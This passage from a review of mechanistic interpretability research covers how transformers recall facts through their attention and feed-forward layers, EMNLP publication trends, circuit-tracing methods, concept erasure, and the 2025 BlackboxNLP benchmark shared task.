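Geva and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of either the attention or the feed-forward sublayers at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early feed-forward sublayers lowered GPT-2's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%. General damage from zeroing ten layers is a less likely explanation for the larger drop, because doing the same to attention had a much smaller effect. For Beats Music, one of the large sub-updates comes from a cell in layer 20 whose value vector has "Technology", "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud" among its top tokens. The researchers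 found such examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

### Arrival of the relation

The relation tokens, such as "is owned", seem to need less processing than the subject tokens. In a gradient-based analysis, the relation tokens influenced the answer mainly in the first few layers, while the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the network.

The evidence for this step is weaker than for enrichment. Blocking the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 had no clear effect. In GPT-J, blocking the non-subject positions anywhere in layers 5 to 20 cut the probability by about 20%, but by less than 5% when the first position stayed visible.

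Later work on newer models gives this step some support. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) trained linear classifiers to identify the relation from what each attention head adds just before the answer. In four LLaMA 3 and Qwen3 models, the classifiers picked the right relation out of five in about 90% of cases. Accuracy was about 65% when they used only what the heads read from the subject's last token. These results show that information about the relation reaches the last position, though the model may not use it.

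In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) intervened on the information that specifies what to retrieve. They asked models, for example, which continent Kenya is in. At the last position, they separated a direction that distinguishes the requested country from directions that distinguish the continents. In Qwen-2.5-3B, reversing the country direction changed both the answer and the continent information in later layers, at a stage when that information was still forming. This fits the idea that the request guides retrieval. In a related test, however, the request and retrieval stages partly overlapped in Gemma, and changing the request had no effect across any sustained range of layers in Llama. The questions were also very narrow because they all used the same relation.

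### Attribute extraction

By the middle-upper layers, the vector at "Music" gives high scores to many related words, and the model has to select "Apple". Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output at "by" onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction event whenever the top token matched the model's final answer. The extraction rate is the share of queries with at least one such event.

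| | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.3% | 41% |

In GPT-2, blocking the subject positions reduced attention's extraction rate to 30.2%, and blocking all the others reduced it to 31.5%. The rate was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token. At extraction events, the answer's average rank in the subject's own projection was about 1,000, so attention was not simply copying the subject's top word. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since giving the attention layers subject vectors from early layers lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%.

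The attention heads' weights contain some of the associations. Geva and colleagues combined each head's value and output matrices and multiplied the result by the embedding matrix on both sides to score every pair of input and output tokens. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". These results were evidence against the common view that only feed-forward layers store facts.

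Some of these mappings are closer to guesses from a name. One head links "van" to "Amsterdam", which is the right answer for the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, but the head would give the same answer for many other people with "van" in their names. The calculation also uses the token's original embedding, whereas a head in a running model takes the enriched vector as input.

The study includes only correct answers, so it doesn't show what happens when a model recalls the wrong fact. Both the attributes rate and the extraction rate rely on vocabulary projection, which is only approximate, especially in early layers. Attention knockout can miss indirect paths. If "is" has already picked up information about Beats Music in an early layer, that information can still reach "by" through "is" after the researchers block attention from "by" to the subject. Blocking several layers at once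 reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out.

### Several routes to one answer

In the three-step account, the last position uses the relation to select one attribute from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the selection happens by addition. Working mainly with Pythia-2.8B, they calculated how much each component directly raises the score of each possible answer, and split every attention head's contribution by the token it came from. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

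- Subject heads read the subject and raise its attributes, whatever the question. One still raises "basketball" for "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads read the relation and raise many possible answers to it, such as the names of countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers raise many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the correct one.

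Suppose that for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 and the others have 2 each, although each group of heads raised another word's score as much as that of "Italy".

This account still includes enrichment, since the subject heads read from the enriched subject, and attention still brings the attributes to the last position. But the relation now contributes directly to the answer as well as guiding the search for it. Addition may also help explain why almost a third of GPT-2's queries had no extraction event in attention, since an attention layer can raise the answer's score without ranking it first. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens,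 so it is uncertain how far the four categories generalise.

### Knowledge or patterns of expression

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue that feed-forward weights store "token expression patterns", which they don't consider knowledge. They applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often occurs with plural nouns but doesn't require one. Suppressing such neurons changed BERT's preferred form in at most 5.2% of cases.

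They also tested whether ROME's edits carry over to other ways of stating the same fact. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

The toothache example is the more damaging one, because an edit that fails in reverse may resemble the way a model stores facts anyway. Language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and the recall mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues describe runs in only one direction. A failed edit also does not show that the layer had no part in storing the fact, since Hase and colleagues found that a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored. Niu and colleagues' results count against the idea that a few cells or one edited layer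 contain a complete fact. They do not contradict the finding that early feed-forward layers add related words to the subject, because that finding does not depend on those words amounting to knowledge.

Feed-forward layers can store facts in the simple sense of giving the right output for each input. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, built such layers directly from lists of facts and showed that transformer blocks can use them for recall. The number of facts that W parameters can hold grows in proportion to W/log W, the best possible rate. Their construction spreads each fact over all the cells in the layer, and they argue that storing facts in individual cells would use the parameters less efficiently. Because these layers were built directly, layers produced by training may work differently.

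### Other model families

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main tests on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In GPT models, early feed-forward layers mattered most at the last subject token, as in the earlier tests. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and cancelling them sharply reduced a version of the attributes rate that also accepts words with similar meanings. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen-based models rely more on early attention to recall facts.

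Another of their tests supports the opposite conclusion. They restored the subject's state in a noisy run while holding either attention or feed-forward outputs at their noisy values in the layers where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much the restoration effect fell.

| Model | Feed-forward held | Attention held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
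| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

Feed-forward layers mattered far more in all four models. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, and they rely more on the cancelling test. But in that test LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like the Qwen models, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Early attention also has to combine the tokens of a name, such as "Beats" and "Music", before any layer can look up facts about the whole. Cancelling early attention could therefore prevent enrichment even if the facts are in the feed-forward layers. The results still place enrichment early and at the last subject token, but how much attention and feed-forward layers each contribute may differ between models.

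Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied enrichment in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. They froze the subject's vectors after a given layer and looked for the earliest layer where the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, much earlier than the layers where GPT-2's attributes rate peaks. The models differ, but vocabulary projection may also miss attributes already present in early layers.

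They then searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the real subject, feeding the skipped layers vectors from a different subject. Most facts needed several layers, but LLaMA could skip at least one layer along the way in 33% of cases, and Qwen in 79%. When they let the search use later layers too, they found a different set that worked for more than 80% of the facts in each model. In 44.5% of cases, LLaMA needed both the finished subject vector and information from the subject's earlier layers.

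Hochman and colleagues suggest that this could explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If a fact needs several steps of processing, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether the models ever use the alternative sets of layers in normal operation.

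## The growth of component and circuit studies at EMNLP

The interpretability workshop BlackboxNLP has met every year since 2018, and its ninth edition was scheduled for late October 2026 in Budapest, again alongside EMNLP (BlackboxNLP, 2026). The best count of papers in the interpretability track at the main conferences comes from *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), an EMNLP paper that Geva co-wrote. Interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP combined rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. This 78% increase was the largest among the six long-running tracks compared.

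This category is far wider than mechanistic interpretability because it covers any paper that tries to understand how language systems behave, including studies that don't examine a model's internals. The 2023 figure also includes the EMNLP track "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", whose name suggests that some of its papers were about building models.

EMNLP itself has also grown. The first meeting accepted 14 papers, while the 2025 conference received 8,174 submissions and accepted 3,228 papers, including Findings, according to ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025). The number of circuit papers could therefore rise a good deal without their share changing.

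EMNLP also publishes only part of the field's work. Mosbach and colleagues left out BlackboxNLP, machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the forums and company websites where researchers publish much of their mechanistic work. Elhage and colleagues, for example, published their transformer circuits framework on a website run by the AI company Anthropic. The counts are therefore evidence of growth in interpretability as a whole, but they don't separate out mechanistic work.

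### Tracing information without patching

Researchers found the early circuits by patching components one at a time, using pairs of prompts they had designed by hand. At EMNLP 2024, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, replaced patching with a calculation that needs only one run of the model. They score each term z in the residual stream's sum by how close it is to the total y:

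proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. A term's importance is its proximity divided by the total for all terms. For example, the terms (2, 1) and (0, 1) add up to y = (2, 2). Their proximities are 3 and 1, so their importances are 75% and 25%. The method starts from the final vector, keeps the terms whose importance is above a threshold such as 4%, and repeats the calculation for the vectors those terms came from.

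Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on 50 examples to trace the GPT-2 small circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. It found most of the published heads, along with others that were active on nearly every sentence. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. Patching would miss such heads because the model uses them for both of the prompts being compared.

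They also found a problem with an earlier circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original study used start years ending in 01 as the control, but the model still has to avoid 00 in that case, and the same heads were just as important. With start years ending in 00, those heads became less important, so a patching result can depend on a small choice in the control prompt.

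Because the method doesn't need paired prompts, Ferrando and Voita could also run it on ordinary web text. In Llama 2 7B, the important components differed between parts of speech, and some heads were active mainly on code or multilingual text. However, a term can make up most of a vector without affecting the answer, so these routes are not causal evidence.

Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, combined this method with patching to study how a worked example helps a model do arithmetic. A typical prompt was "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". In Pythia-12B, the example raised accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%. They kept the problems that the model solved only with the example, then copied activations from the prompt with the example into the one without it. Copying had the largest effect at the example's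 result, "8", in early layers and at the final equals sign in later layers, which suggests that information moves from the "8" to the equals sign.

They then changed the example. Accuracy started at 100% because of how they had selected the problems. It fell to 69.4% when they changed the numbers being added, to 37.4% when they made the result wrong, and to 30.6% when they wrote it in an inconsistent format, such as "eight" for "8". Polyakov and colleagues conclude that a consistent format matters more than a correct result, but a wrong result lowered accuracy nearly as much as an inconsistent format.

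Another EMNLP 2025 paper, *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carrying in addition, with different heads handling carries of different lengths. These heads do not attend to the whole sequence, and the paper says this is why the model struggles with long additions.

### Memory cells for languages and concepts

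Two other EMNLP 2025 papers build directly on the key-value view of feed-forward layers. Earlier studies had suggested that multilingual models convert text into a shared, largely English-centred form in the early layers and convert it back near the end. Tezuka and Inoue (2025) proposed in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* that particular memory cells carry out these conversions. In layers 1 to 20, they scored each cell by how far its sub-update moved the residual stream towards the average vector of the shared form. In layers 21 to 32, they used the average vector of the output language instead.

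They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the early layers of LLaMA3-8B, 0.2% of the model's total. On questions the model had answered fairly well, scores started at about 0.65 and fell by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered scores by at most 0.04. The highest-scoring neurons clearly matter, but the larger drops in Italian and Dutch are odd, because those languages were already closest to English inside the model and should need the least conversion. The neurons may therefore do something else as well.

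Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to remove everything a model knows about a concept such as Harry Potter. Geva is a co-author of this paper too. Since one value vector can mix several concepts, their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder to separate them:

1. Project the autoencoder's features onto the vocabulary, and select those whose top or bottom tokens belong to the concept.
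2. Run the autoencoder on the model's value vectors to find the ones that strongly activate those features.
3. Set the features to negative values in those vectors, reconstruct the vectors and write them back into the model.

The researchers tested PISCES on eleven concepts against four other methods. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages of the unedited model's scores. RMU and ELM retrain the model, while MEMIT edits individual facts. The last column shows accuracy on the concept after further training on related text that did not contain the answers.

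| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

On Llama, the main advantage of PISCES over RMU is that the model relearns less. On Gemma-2-2B, PISCES also did better on similar topics, at 84.1% compared with RMU's 77.2%. Barez and colleagues contrast PISCES with methods that mainly suppress unwanted outputs. But if the Llama model can recover 65% of its accuracy without seeing the answers, much of the knowledge must still be in the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that attention heads, which PISCES doesn't edit, may also store some of it. PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having features that match the concept. It worked well for golf and baseball but worse for uranium,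 where such features were missing.

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edited value vectors to stop a model from reciting a passage when given its opening. They chose cells using Ferrando and Voita's proximity score, then changed their value vectors to lower the next word's score while changing other words' scores as little as possible. Of 634 passages that OLMo-7B had reproduced closely, 24% were still recoverable with several ways of generating text after at most five vector updates per passage. The closest earlier method left 32% recoverable and used about 75 times as many updates. They don't claim to have removed the underlying information.

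### The benchmark and the 2025 shared task

It is hard to tell which of these methods works best, because most papers choose their own tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, tasks and paired prompts. BlackboxNLP then turned the benchmark into an open competition, in which four teams entered ten methods across two tracks (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

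In the circuit localization track, entrants had to find the connections that a model needs for a task, such as completing the sentence about John and Mary. They could score every connection by importance or submit nine circuits, the smallest with 0.1% of the connections and the largest with 50%. The organisers evaluated each circuit as follows:

1. They ran the model on a prompt, but replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a paired prompt that has a different answer.
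2. They measured m, the difference between the logits of the two answers.
3. They calculated faithfulness, f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)), where "full" is the unaltered model and "empty" is the model with everything replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full model has f = 1.
4. They plotted f against circuit size and calculated two areas.

The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), and lower is better. Suppose f is 1.5 at every size because the circuits leave out components that work against the right answer. The CPR is then 1.5, which is good, but the CMD is 0.5, which is poor. CPR favours methods that find helpful components, while CMD favours circuits that reproduce what the whole model does, including its mistakes.

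The table shows results on the John and Mary task for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5-0.5B.

| Method | GPT-2: CPR | GPT-2: CMD | Qwen: CPR | Qwen: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.75 | – | 0.72 |
| Gradient-based baseline | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Averaged scores | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Filtered connections | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

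The baseline uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which takes much less compute than running every patch. One team averaged the scores from four methods and got the best CPR overall. Another did especially well on CMD by removing connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training prompts. A third scored complete paths from input to output, which worked on GPT-2 but failed on Qwen.

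Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best. The baseline's CMD on this task was already close to zero, which left little room for improvement. The filtering method was also unreliable elsewhere. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a simpler gradient method.

Mueller and colleagues had already run information flow routes on the same task. The CMD was 0.42 for GPT-2, much better than random, but 0.69 for Qwen, close to random. Both were far worse than the gradient-based baseline. This test may put the method at a disadvantage, because it measures only what distinguishes the two prompts, while the routes also include components required for both prompts. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, and on that model information flow routes and the gradient-based baseline identified the circuit's connections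 equally well.

Entrants in the causal variable localization track had to find where a model represents a particular intermediate quantity. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might represent that it has to carry a one. An entrant chooses a vector inside the model, supplies a function that converts it into features, and says which features represent the carry. The organisers run the model on "17+25=" but replace those features with their values from "30+47=", where there is no carry. If the features represent the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

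The strongest baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the vector by training on such swaps. For a city's continent in Llama-3.1-8B, DAS averaged 75% across layers, compared with 68% for selecting individual entries of the vector and 64% for sparse autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues found more generally that autoencoder features were no better than individual entries.

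Only one team entered this track, with two methods that add nonlinear functions to DAS. The simpler method raised the score for continents to 84% and the score for countries from 58% to 70%, but did not improve on DAS for the carry. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough function can find features that the model doesn't have, because the function may compute the quantity itself. The more flexible method did about as well as the simpler one, so there is little reason here to accept that risk.

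### Is the work useful?

Mosbach and colleagues wrote their paper in response to the common criticism that interpretability research rarely gives anyone something to act on. They surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five respondents considered it important. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a big picture or unified understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work lacks practical use, doesn't improve models and isn't actionable. One in ten mentioned the lack of agreed, reliable methods.

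Respondents generally thought that NLP could have progressed without interpretability, but more slowly. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may see only the most successful papers. The sample was probably sympathetic to interpretability, since people chose whether to answer the survey.

One reply to the criticism is that most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 also had a 57% chance of being cited more than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from that year. But other tracks also get many of their citations from outside, and most citations of influential interpretability papers were for background. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability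 paper.

The papers that did draw heavily on it provide better evidence. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside the subfield that relied on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, and over a third of them proposed new methods. However, the main examples they give build on studies of which examples to put in a prompt and on datasets for measuring stereotypes, rather than on studies of components or circuits. PISCES and the editing method of Hakimi and colleagues are more relevant to mechanistic work, since both depend on the idea that value vectors write particular words into the residual stream.

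The complaint about a lack of unity is harder to answer. The shared task gives researchers common measures, but the 2025 papers on carrying, worked examples and language conversion each explain one kind of behaviour, usually in a few models. Mosbach and colleagues recommend looking for general findings about architectures and behaviours instead of results that hold for one model.

Several respondents objected to judging the field by its usefulness at all, and one wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science." This is a reasonable defence of work with no immediate application. But if the research aims to explain, it matters even more that its explanations are correct, so the concern some respondents raised about the lack of reliable methods still stands.
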